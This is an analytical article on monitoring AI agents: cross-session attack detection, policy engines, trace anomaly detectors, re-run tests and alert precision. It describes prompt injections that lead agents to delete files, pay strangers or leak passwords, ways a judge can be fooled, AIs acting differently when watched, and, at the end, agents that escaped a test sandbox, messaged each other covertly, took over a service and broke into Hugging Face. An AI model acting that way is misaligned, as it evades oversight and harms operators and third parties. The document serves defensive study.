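Once a monitor has linked some sessions, it could give a language model the whole log. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this approach in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* using CSTM-Bench, a collection of synthetic scenarios. Each scenario is a series of sessions with an agent that has a written policy. For example, a customer-support agent may answer questions about orders but must not reveal internal systems.

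The collection has two parts with 54 scenarios each. In each part, 26 scenarios contain an attack, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. The second part has the same attacks in a form that is harder to recognise from any single session.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways: by reading each session separately, the full log at once, or a memory of up to 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected as the most surprising.

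| What the model read | Attacks found, first part | Attacks found, harder part | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session judge had a perfect result on the first part, but it also raised alarms on 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. On the harder part, the session judge and the full-log reader each lost nearly half their recall. The full log never took up more than about 15% of the model's limit, so the model missed attacks that were in its input. In six of the harder scenarios, the model failed to flag an attack in the full log but flagged at least one of the sessions when it read them separately. The harmless material in the full log had apparently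 diluted the evidence.

The memory did best, but the reason is not entirely clear. In the first part, the attack scenarios average about 26 messages and none has more than 40, so a memory of 50 could have held every message unless the program split messages up. The advantage may therefore come from shortening and merging messages rather than from leaving any out. The model also received different instructions with the memory than with the full log, which may have helped.

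The samples are also small. With 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for recall on the harder part is about 54% to 86% for the memory and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz describes the results as directional. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, and nobody had tuned their instructions.

A separate test by Isak and Dressman provides some support. They tried a similar memory that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages, with a Google model as the judge. It caught 72.0% of attacks, compared with 75.0% for their own method and 44.6% for separate sessions. However, in a smaller test, adding 25 copies of one attack session reduced the memory's recall from 59% to 43%, because the copies displaced other evidence. Removing duplicates before ranking should reduce this problem, though near-duplicates would remain.

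### What an operator needs to link sessions

An operator can often link its own agents' sessions with certainty, without clustering. When an agent delegates work, the harness can give each new session the identifiers of the original task and the session that started it. Suppose a coordinating agent starts 40 sessions and each exports 50 customer records, below a limit of 100 per session. The shared task identifier lets the monitor add up the exports and attribute all 2,000 records to one task.

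The harness should assign these identifiers itself, because a manipulated agent could give false ones. The delegation record should also show on whose behalf the first session started and which permissions it passed on.

Information can also move between sessions that have no task in common. In Azarafrooz's example, an agent reads a password from a settings file, rewrites it as ordinary prose in a later session's weekly digest, and sends it out as an attachment in a third session. Nothing marks the attachment as coming from a protected file. To trace it, the operator needs to log which session wrote each file or memory entry and what that session had read.

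| Link between sessions | What it can connect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier and delegation record | All the agents working on one job | Sessions that someone starts separately |
| User or other principal | One person's activity over weeks | Several accounts |
| Origin of files and memory entries | Information that passes from one session to another | Copies that leave the logged systems |
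| Similar content | Related requests from unconnected accounts | Related requests with little in common; large clusters of routine work |

The operator usually has the first three, but a model provider sees only the requests that reach its own models, so it may have to rely on accounts and content. If a campaign uses models from two providers, each provider sees only part of it.

### Keeping the content and who gets to read it

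A monitor can connect a session to one from two weeks ago only if some record of the earlier session still exists. This conflicts with zero data retention, where a provider promises business customers not to store their prompts or the model's replies.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, with exceptions for some customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

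Many customers could not accept the data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. In September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement and, until it was ready, let eligible customers use two of the models without retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff to investigate.

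OpenAI had previewed a similar system two weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify that its staff were unable to read the content, because OpenAI had not yet published the technical details.

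Technology can make such promises easier to verify. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses remote attestation, which lets a server prove what software it is running. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. An appeal is difficult if the provider cannot see the conversation that led to the customer's suspension.

Agent logs contain employees' requests, so an operator that links sessions by principal also builds a detailed record of each employee's work. Clustering doesn't require names, so the monitor can replace names with random codes and let an investigator look up the real names only after a review confirms a problem.

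The operator can also keep less of each session. A list of components like Isak and Dressman's takes a few bytes per session and reveals little, but the operator can't use it to search old sessions for a kind of attack that experts describe later. Embeddings allow such searches, but they still carry information about the text, and a reviewer can't read them to learn what happened. A reasonable compromise is to keep embeddings and scores for every session and the full text only for those above a modest suspicion score. This loses the text of any session that looked harmless at the time, which could be most of the sessions in a carefully divided attack.

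## Judging behavior without a history

A support agent answers customers' questions about their bills. An hour after its operator switches it to a new model, one session exports a table of 52,000 customers to an internal file store. The agent has never accessed this table. The export could come from an attack, the new model's usual behavior or a legitimate new task. The only long baseline describes the old model.

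The operator still knows the agent's job, the request and whose permissions the agent is using. None of these depends on the agent's past behavior, so the operator can judge the export against any of them.

### Comparing actions with a declared role

Specification-based intrusion detection compares a program's actions with a written description of what the program is supposed to do. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt developed it in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997). They wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with administrator rights, and their software searched audit records for violations. A specification for a program that looks up user names might, for example, let it read public files, listen on one network port and start one other program. Any other operation would be a violation, even on the program's first run.

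A written specification avoids two problems of learned profiles. A rare but legitimate operation raises no alarm if the specification allows it, and there is no learning period in which an attack could be recorded as normal. However, someone has to know in advance what the program should do, which is harder for an agent, whose work arrives as requests in ordinary language.

Some systems use exact rules. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, each rule has a condition that compares a recorded field with a value, and an action, which is to allow, deny, audit or block. For example, an operator could block any session that makes more than 50 tool calls. Such a rule gives the same result every time, but it can use only the fields that the software records, and these don't include whether a data export helps to answer a customer's question.

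Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes semantic governance policies, a preview feature that lets operators write rules in plain English and uses a language model to interpret them. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent. The gateway sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with the agent's rules and the conversation. A language model in the engine checks whether the call complies with the rules and whether it matches what the user asked for. If either check fails, the agent receives an explanation in place of the call.

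*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to the company's own addresses until the earnings release. The engine allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then opens a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete some draft forecasts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the second check stops the call because the user never asked to delete anything.

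The operator does not need to rewrite these rules when the agent's model changes. Google's engine can read the formats of several providers and applies the same policies to all of them. A rule against exporting customer tables, for example, remains valid immediately after an update.

But a rule catches only what its author foresaw. If the support agent's only rule limits refunds, the rule check won't stop an export. Allowing only listed actions, as Ko and colleagues did, would catch the export but also block every legitimate task the author forgot to list. Operators usually respond by adding exceptions, and with enough of them the list no longer restricts much.

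Using a language model to interpret rules has other problems. Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the engine records verdicts without enforcing them. The engine also needs the relevant facts. For example, it can't apply the rule about quarterly results unless the agent's instructions include the earnings date. It doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A written policy doesn't guarantee good judgments. All the agents in CSTM-Bench had one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed many of the harder attacks.

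### Asking whether an action serves the request

A role describes everything an agent may do, but a request usually needs only a small part of that. In Shavit's experiment, checking calls against the session's own task caught far more prompt injections than checking them against a baseline of earlier sessions.

A language model can make this check by reading the trace. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this while the agent is still working. Every few steps, the model reads the instruction and everything the agent has done so far. It then outputs a verdict and, if something is wrong, the number of the first faulty step. If that is step 7, the software can return the agent to its state after step 6 instead of restarting the task.

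Liu and colleagues created training data by making a faulty version of each of 31,742 correct traces. They replaced a correct thought or tool call with a wrong one, inserted a pointless detour, or changed the situation so that the agent carried on when it should have stopped. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace to fit the fault. Because the researchers had chosen where to put each fault, they did not need people to label the data. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

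General-purpose models struggled to recognise the faulty traces and did even worse at finding the faulty step. TrajAD did better at both. But its test data came from the same process as its training data, so it may partly have learned what artificial faults look like.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, collects faults that nobody planted. Its 31,264 traces come from running agents with six different models on a standard set of tool-use tasks, and 26,503 of them form the public set with the most reliable labels. The faults include changing data before resolving an ambiguity in the request, and ignoring an error while moving on to something riskier.

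The agents passed the tasks' own tests in 31,135 runs, but 9.3% of those runs still contained a fault. A monitor that checks only whether the agent completed the task would miss all of these faults.

Two people independently labelled 300 of the traces, and the dataset's labels matched the final human verdict on 93.3% of them. Most traces are normal, so even calling every trace normal would have been right about 85% of the time, if the 300 had the same mix as the main test set.

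Liu and colleagues then trained a detector based on Gemma 3 12B, a model that operators can run on their own machines. They tested it on 2,646 traces, 14.8% of which were labeled as having a fault.

| Detector | F1 score | Share of traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B after training | 0.729 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 without training | 0.427 | 42% to 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B without training | 0.372 | 42% to 50% |

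The untrained models raised far too many alarms. A detector that flags 42% of traces when only 14.8% are faulty must be flagging at least 32% of the normal ones. The trained detector found 81% of the faulty traces. These figures imply that about a third of its alarms were false and that it flagged about 7% of normal traces. At 2,000 sessions a day, that would mean roughly 145 false alarms. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they might need less training to do this well.

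The trained detector kept its advantage on traces from an agent model that its training data did not include, which matters particularly after an update. This suggests that what makes a step careless depends less on the model than an agent's habits do. The tasks were of the same kind, so the result does not show that the detector would work on a different job.

Most of these faults come from carelessness rather than manipulation, and a manipulated agent may carry out its new instructions very carefully. The check also depends on how specific the request is. An agent needs very little to answer "Why was I charged twice?", but an instruction to do whatever it takes to keep a customer happy could justify almost anything. Because the judge reads the same documents as the agent, an attacker can also include instructions for the judge.

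### Re-running a session with something removed

An operator who suspects that a document caused an action can remove the document and run the session again. Suppose the customer who complained about the double charge attached a PDF. The operator reruns the session without the PDF's text, using a simulated system so that nothing is exported a second time. If the agent doesn't attempt the export this time, the PDF probably caused it.

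One repetition is not enough, because the agent might have behaved differently anyway. If the export occurs in all three runs with the PDF and in none of the three runs without it, the probability of getting that split by chance is 1 in 20. With five runs of each kind, it is 1 in 252.

This test is misleading when the task depends on the document. An agent that pays invoices will stop paying if the operator removes the invoice, even if the invoice contained no attack.

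*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's behavior without needing a history. At each step, the software runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral instruction in place of the user's request. If the agent proposes the same tool call in both runs, the tool results probably prompted it. For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and one review contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. The agent proposes the payment in both runs, so the software stops it. A payment that the user requested would appear only in the first run.

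On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, MELON stopped more attacks than the defenses it was compared with and interfered less with the agent's legitimate work.

It roughly doubles the number of model calls, though. It can also raise a false alarm when the user has told the agent to follow a document, such as a to-do list, because the list leads to the same actions even without the request. And it can miss an instruction that works only together with the request. For example, if an invoice contains a fraudulent account number, the agent uses it only when someone has asked for a payment.

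Both kinds of re-run work immediately after an update because they compare the current model with itself. They also help distinguish a manipulated session from a changed tendency. If the support agent exports the table whether or not the PDF is present, the PDF is not the cause, and the operator should look at the new model or the rest of the configuration.

### Comparing the agent with the person behind it

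When an agent works for a particular employee, the operator can compare what it accesses with what that employee normally uses. Suppose a sales manager's agent opens 20 folders to prepare a report. In the three months before getting the agent, the manager opened 15 of them, and colleagues in the same job opened another four. Neither the manager nor those colleagues had opened the last folder, which holds payroll data. The manager's permissions may allow the agent to open it, but someone should check why the agent did so for a sales report.

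A model update doesn't change the manager's or the colleagues' past, but the logs have to show both the agent and the person it was working for. According to Exabeam's *Seeing the invisible*, Google's logs for its Gemini Enterprise agents record who requested an agent, when, from where and with which tools. Google Cloud calls its method of recording agent activity "dual-attribution logging".

The comparison should cover the kinds of data an agent uses, not the amount. People delegate work partly because an agent can read more than they can, so high volume is expected.

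Delegation also gradually makes the manager's own baseline less useful. If a profile includes the agent's actions, they soon far outnumber the manager's, as with the employee whose agent opened 400 files a day. A separate profile of the manager shrinks, because the agent now opens the folders. With a 90-day window, nothing from before the handover is left after 90 days. The operator can save a copy of the earlier record, but it goes out of date as the manager's job changes. Colleagues who still do the work themselves are a better reference, while any remain.

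There is little evidence of how well this works. In Shavit's test, again the closest, a baseline of earlier sessions missed about three-quarters of the calls made by someone who had taken over another user's session. Many people also use agents for work they never did before, and this comparison would flag much of it.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines statistics with some of these references. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that the system was in private preview. It analyzes traces after the agent has acted, whereas semantic governance checks a call before it runs.

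Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* divides the work into three layers.

| Layer | How it works | What history it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First pass over all sessions | Statistics and small machine-learning models | Google gives no learning period |
| Analysis of flagged sessions | A language model gives a verdict and an explanation | The session itself |
| Analysis of individual tool calls | A detailed look at each call, its state and its parameters | Earlier steps of the same conversation |

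The later layers check for problems that don't require a baseline to identify, including an agent abandoning its declared role, using a tool unsafely, or repeating the same steps in an endless loop.

It is less clear whether the first layer compares a session with the agent's past, other agents or earlier parts of the same session. The choice determines how well the layer works after an update. Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents* documents the record that enrols an agent in the service. The record identifies the agent by its resource name and has no field for the model or prompt. The service might find the model's name in the traces, but Google doesn't say whether a change of model resets anything.

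According to Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, its software calculates each agent's normal range from the last 30 days of activity. Two weeks after a model update, about half of the activity behind that range would still come from the old model.

At least one of Google's detectors needs no data from earlier sessions. The Token Misuse detector is designed to catch sessions that run up costs by producing useless text. It looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next, and Google's Gemini model then checks whether the unusual sessions are legitimate work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports that Google tested the detector on simulated legal document reviews. Adding it raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but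 legitimate work. The test covered only this kind of misuse, so it provides little evidence about how well the detector would catch data theft.

Filtering sessions before a language model reads them saves money but limits what the model can catch. If a manipulated session makes one ordinary read and sends one ordinary email, the statistical filter may not flag it, and it would never reach the language model. Semantic governance checks every proposed call, with no such filter.

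Pogorelec cites an example from Google that is similar to the support agent's export. A user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual enough to deserve a closer look. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the operator gets a finding about that session, with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a real anomaly and a list of the detectors that flagged it.

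### The support agent's export

Suppose the support agent had 6,000 sessions on the old model and has had 80 on the new one, including the session with the export. The customer in that session asked about a double charge and attached a PDF. The agent uses the permissions of the employee who supervises its work. The table shows what the operator might find.

| Reference | Finding | Effect of the model update |
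|---|---|---|
| Sessions on the old model | None of 6,000 touched the table | Shows that the export is new, but the new model may simply work differently |
| Other sessions on the new model | None of 79 touched the table | Still valid, but based on few sessions |
| Declared role | The agent may read only the record of the customer it is helping | None |
| Task | A question about one bill doesn't require 52,000 records | None, if the judging model is unchanged |
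| Re-runs | Export in five of five runs with the PDF and none of five without | None, because all the runs use the new model |
| Supervising employee | Has never exported the table, though two colleagues do so every quarter | None, if the employee's own actions are logged separately |

The new model's own history is weak evidence because, by the rule of three, 79 sessions without an export are compatible with an export rate of nearly 4%. The other references are enough to show that the export was wrong, and the re-runs suggest that the PDF caused it.

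The findings would be different if the new model tended to copy a table and search the copy. The export would also occur without the PDF, and probably in other sessions about double charges. The old model would not make the export when given the same ticket. Copying 52,000 records to answer one question would still be excessive for the agent's role and task, but the remedy would be a tighter permission or a better prompt rather than an investigation into the customer.

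Suppose the supervising employee, not a customer, had started the session and asked for a list of everyone who had been charged twice. The export serves this request, and there is no suspicious document to remove. Only the declared role still forbids the export, because whoever wrote the rule was thinking of single customers. The employee has never exported the table before either, but the request explains why they need it now. Someone with authority over the data should decide whether to allow an exception, since an employee's request does not automatically justify access to every customer's record.

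Using a single reference would have given the wrong result in at least one of these cases. The task check alone would approve the employee's request without testing whether the role allows it, and the role rule alone would block all three exports without showing which one was an attack.

A check before the call could have prevented the export. According to Pogorelec, the Token Misuse checks in Google's anomaly detector run about two minutes behind the conversation, which is soon enough to start an investigation but too late to stop a copy that takes ten seconds.

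### When the judging model changes

A language model that judges an agent can change in the same ways as the agent's own model. After a silent update, it might become stricter and flood analysts with alerts, or become more lenient and miss attacks. Either change could look like a change in the agent's behavior. Liu's GPT-4o judge illustrates the risk, because its apparent effect on an agent vanished and came back while the version name stayed the same.

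The risk is greatest when the agent and its judge use the same model, since one update then changes both. If the updated agent tends to copy whole tables, the updated judge may also rate this as a sensible way to answer a question. Even without an update, a model may fail to recognize that an action is harmful until someone explains the problem, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 when an agent looked up the answer to its own task.

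The operator can check the judge against a fixed set of saved traces whose correct verdicts people have already agreed on. Suppose the judge used to flag four of the set's 200 harmless traces. After an update, it flags 14 more and clears two of the original four, for a total of 16. Ordinary variation would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 2 only about once in 240 comparisons. The false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 8%, so an agent with 2,000 harmless sessions a day would now cause about 160 false alerts a day instead of 40.

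The set also needs harmful traces, because a judge that has become too lenient would still score well on harmless ones. Many of the traces should be borderline. A judge will probably still flag a blatant theft after almost any update, but a trace it used to flag half the time may reveal a small change immediately. The operator should therefore run the judge on each trace several times before the update, to measure how much the verdicts vary when the judge hasn't changed.

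These checks should run on a schedule as well as after announced updates. The log should also record the judge's model, instructions and settings with every verdict, as it does for the agent. If possible, the operator should avoid updating the agent and the judge in the same week. When both have to change, the operator can run the old judge on the new agent's traces to see whether the agent or the judge caused a jump in alerts.

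An operator that runs the judge on its own machines, as is possible with the OpenClawBench detector, can keep the weights fixed so that no provider can change them silently. The judge can still become outdated when the agent gets new tools or duties, so people need to periodically label some recent traces and add them to the test set. The old traces should stay in the set because only they allow a comparison with the judge's earlier verdicts.

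## Testing the monitor and reading its alerts

Checking the judging model after an update shows whether its verdicts have shifted. The operator also needs to know whether the whole setup, from the logs to the analyst who opens an alert, finds harm without producing too many false alarms. That depends heavily on how rare harm is.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an operator's agents run 20,000 sessions a day, two of which are harmful. A detector catches 80% of harmful sessions (its recall) and flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises an average of 1.6 true alerts and about 200 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 0.8%.

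The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. When π is 1 in 10,000, lowering F improves precision far more than raising R does. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting F to 0.1% would raise it to 7%. For half the alerts to be true, F would have to fall to 0.008%, or one false alert per 12,500 harmless sessions.

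People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to overlook how rare the thing it detects is. This is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms if most were false, even when there were few enough to investigate them all.

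His intrusion rate was an assumption, and operators of agents also have to guess their rate of harmful sessions. If 20 of the 20,000 sessions were harmful instead of two, the same detector would have a precision of 7%. It makes sense to calculate precision for several plausible rates.

A false-positive rate also means little without its unit. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool calls and a session has 20 calls, up to 18% of harmless sessions will contain a false alert, or about 3,600 sessions a day. Published rates can be just as misleading. At the rates Brown and colleagues reported on their larger traffic mixes, their cluster monitor would raise roughly 300 to 860 false alerts a day here.

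Agents do have the advantage that copies share their mistakes, so 150 of the day's 200 false alerts may come from one broken tool. An analyst who sees those alerts grouped can deal with them in one investigation. But an attack that triggers the same alert could go unnoticed in the group, so the analyst should still check a few sessions that differ from the rest.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only sessions that both flag. If their errors are independent, 0.01% of harmless sessions trigger both, or two a day. Recall falls to 64%, which leaves 1.3 true alerts a day, but precision rises from 0.8% to 39%.

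The two detectors probably aren't independent, though. A month-end job can be both unusually large and full of unfamiliar files, so a volume detector and a novelty detector will both flag it. If the second detector flags 20% of the harmless sessions that the first flagged, 40 false alerts a day remain and precision is only 3%.

The operator can measure how much two detectors' errors overlap without running any attacks. If the errors are independent and the second detector has a 1% false-positive rate, it should flag about two of 200 harmless sessions that the first detector flagged. If it flags 40, it is mostly repeating the first detector's mistakes.

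Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to err at the same time. For example, one could look for database requests that match no known session, while another checks whether the agent's actions serve the user's request. But a faulty harness release that drops session identifiers and truncates the user's request could trigger both, so the overlap in their errors needs measuring during updates as well as in weeks without them.

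An attack that looks normal to one detector may also look normal to the other, so the pair's true recall could differ from 64%. The operator can put sessions that both detectors flag at the top of the queue and still keep those that only one flags.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Most detectors appear most accurate when their developers test them on a random sample of held-out sessions. Suppose an invoice agent has handled 30 sessions for each of 100 suppliers, all on one model version. If a random fifth of the sessions are held out for testing, almost every supplier in the test set will also be in the training set. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the detector handles a new supplier or a new model.

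Zavrak's detector did much worse on new tasks than on tasks it was trained on. For a similar reason, Axelsson questioned a 1990s evaluation that reported low false-alarm rates. The developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data, so he thought the evaluation had not sufficiently tested the systems' ability to avoid false alarms.

An operator should therefore leave out larger units as well:

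| Left out of training | What the result predicts |
|---|---|
| Random sessions | Performance on more of the same work |
| The most recent weeks | Performance as the work gradually changes |
| A whole type of task | Performance when the agent gets a new duty |
| A whole model version | Performance just after an update |

For the last test, the operator trains on all versions except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each version. The number of versions matters more than the number of sessions. Suppose the false-positive rates on five versions are 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.4% and 18%. The average is 4.5%, but the useful finding is that one update would have flooded the analysts with false alerts. Even five updates without trouble would be weak evidence, because the true share of updates that cause trouble could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

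Few operators will have saved traces from five versions. The rest can collect more by running other available models in the same harness, although a model from another provider may differ from the current one more than the next update will.

### Replaying an update

Testing on a held-out version shows how a detector performs on unfamiliar sessions, but a live monitor also changes as it learns from them. To test the effect of this learning, the operator can replay a past update. This requires the raw events from a few weeks before and after the update, and a copy of the monitor as it was before those events. The operator replays the events in order, lets the baseline adapt as usual, and counts the alerts. Inserting the same set of harmful traces at several points shows whether detection also changes.

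The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Period | False alerts a day | Harmful traces caught |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the update | 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Day of the update | 3,100 | 41 of 50 |
| Rest of the first week | 900 | 33 of 50 |
| Second week | 210 | 24 of 50 |

By the second week, the monitor's baseline mixes behavior from two models, and because this widens the range it treats as normal, it misses harmful sessions it used to catch. Someone who counted only alerts would conclude that the monitor had recovered.

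On the day of the update, precision falls to 0.05%, and an attacker could take advantage of the many false alerts. Axelsson mentions the old security wisdom that the best time to get around a burglar alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms.

The operator should also replay a period with no update, because the number of alerts varies even without one. In a third replay, the operator can leave the update out of the deployment records to see how the monitor would handle an unannounced one. A replay can't show how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call, so the operator needs to test blocking separately, with live agents in a simulated system.

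### Planting harmful traces

Real attacks are too rare to use for measuring recall. The example detector misses one harmful session every two or three days. If reviewers read 500 random unflagged sessions from one day, they have about a 1% chance of finding the missed session.

The operator therefore has to plant known cases. If the monitor catches 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 67% to 89%. The cases should cover all three aims of monitoring. For stolen credentials, testers can use an agent's key from outside its harness. For manipulation, they can record agents responding to malicious documents in a simulated system. Testing for changed tendencies requires many sessions, so testers can, for example, replace a tenth of the day's traffic with sessions from another model.

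Testers need to pair each manipulated trace with a harmless one that differs only in the malicious text. If the monitor flags both, it may be reacting to the test setup or to the model that produced the traces. Testers also need to record new traces after each model update, since the old ones reflect the previous model's behavior.

Varying the size of the harm in tests shows how small a harm the monitor can detect. A monitor may catch a session that copies 50,000 records and one that copies 500, but miss one that copies five. The operator can then decide whether to tolerate a loss of five records or set stricter permissions.

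Sending analysts some planted alerts without warning helps test their response, because a correct alert achieves little if the analyst dismisses it. All planted traces must stay out of the data used to train the baseline.

### Changing the number of copies

The next test runs 5, 50 and 500 copies of the agent on the same mix of work, with one copy misbehaving in the same way each time. A monitor that relies on totals for a shared credential may detect the misbehaving copy among five but miss it among 500. Tripling the number of well-behaved copies within an hour is also worth trying, to check whether the monitor wrongly flags the growth as an attack.

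Testers can break a tool that every copy of the agent uses. If the monitor sends 500 separate alerts instead of grouping them, a real alert that arrives at the same time will probably wait a long time for review.

### Time to detection and time without a baseline

After an agent does something harmful, the monitor has to raise an alert, someone has to open it, and that person has to decide what to do before the agent is stopped. Measuring each step separately shows which ones cause most of the delay. Microsoft's offline detections, for example, can take up to 48 hours to appear in a report. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average.

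An average time to detection leaves out attacks that the monitor never detects. A monitor that catches one attack in ten within a minute and misses the rest has a better average than one that catches all ten within an hour. The share of planted attacks stopped within a minute, an hour and a day is more informative.

The operator should also record what share of the time the monitor has a valid baseline, meaning one that describes the running configuration and has passed its checks. If the team edits the prompt every five days and each new baseline takes three days to build, the agent runs without one 60% of the time. If recall is 80% with a valid baseline and 30% without, overall recall is 50%, although testing only in a stable week would have given 80%.

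### Harm that looks normal

Changing the threshold doesn't help if a harmful session looks like ordinary work in everything the monitor measures, because the monitor then flags harmful and harmless sessions at the same rate. With a 1% false-positive rate and two harmful sessions a day, it would flag one harmful session every 50 days on average, among 10,000 false alerts. Detecting these sessions requires different evidence, such as what the user asked for or who is entitled to the data.

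The monitor raises no alert when an agent's normal conduct is already harmful, and it might flag the improvement if someone fixed the agent. Planted traces won't reveal this problem if the testers share the operator's idea of what is normal, so using them doesn't replace comparing the agent's conduct with its written role.

### What organisations report

There is little evidence of how well monitoring works in practice. In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a survey of the problems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

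One gap they list is the lack of established baselines and of thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone reviews it. They mean performance baselines, which are broader than the security baselines in UEBA, but the difficulties overlap. Reliable labels for checking a monitor's verdicts are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across systems, identifiers for tracking agents are not yet standardised, and vendors release new versions faster than customers can adapt their monitoring. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

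Rao and colleagues also warn that AI systems may behave differently when they know they are being monitored. A baseline built from obvious test runs could therefore be misleading. Their report collects statements from participants and papers, so it shows which problems experts recognise but not how common each one is.

In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported on an Abnormal AI survey of security professionals in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Roughly half of the organisations had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

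Abnormal AI sells behavioral security, so it benefits if companies think they need better baselines. The answers are also self-assessments, and an organisation can rate its baselines highly without testing them. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities than from people, which is hard to reconcile with their lower baseline coverage for agents and service accounts.

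In the survey, one software company's security chief described a more basic difficulty. When AI activity lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, the security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, so no detector can compare that traffic with the right baseline.

Many organisations also rely on tools that predate agents. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals in which existing general-purpose tools and processes were the most common way to secure AI, and products made specifically for AI security came last.

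No vendor appears to have published detection rates from before and after an agent's model changed. Google's figures for its Token Misuse detector only compare results with and without the detector. The closest evidence is a test of the OpenClawBench detector on an unfamiliar agent model. A buyer who wants to know what happens during an update should ask the vendor for a replay, or run one during the trial.

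### How OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed an intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment, and they went looking for the answers to their tasks. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes several earlier signals:

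| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared service and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the messages |
| June 27 | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
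| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the shared service unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and replaced it; tests resumed on July 7 |
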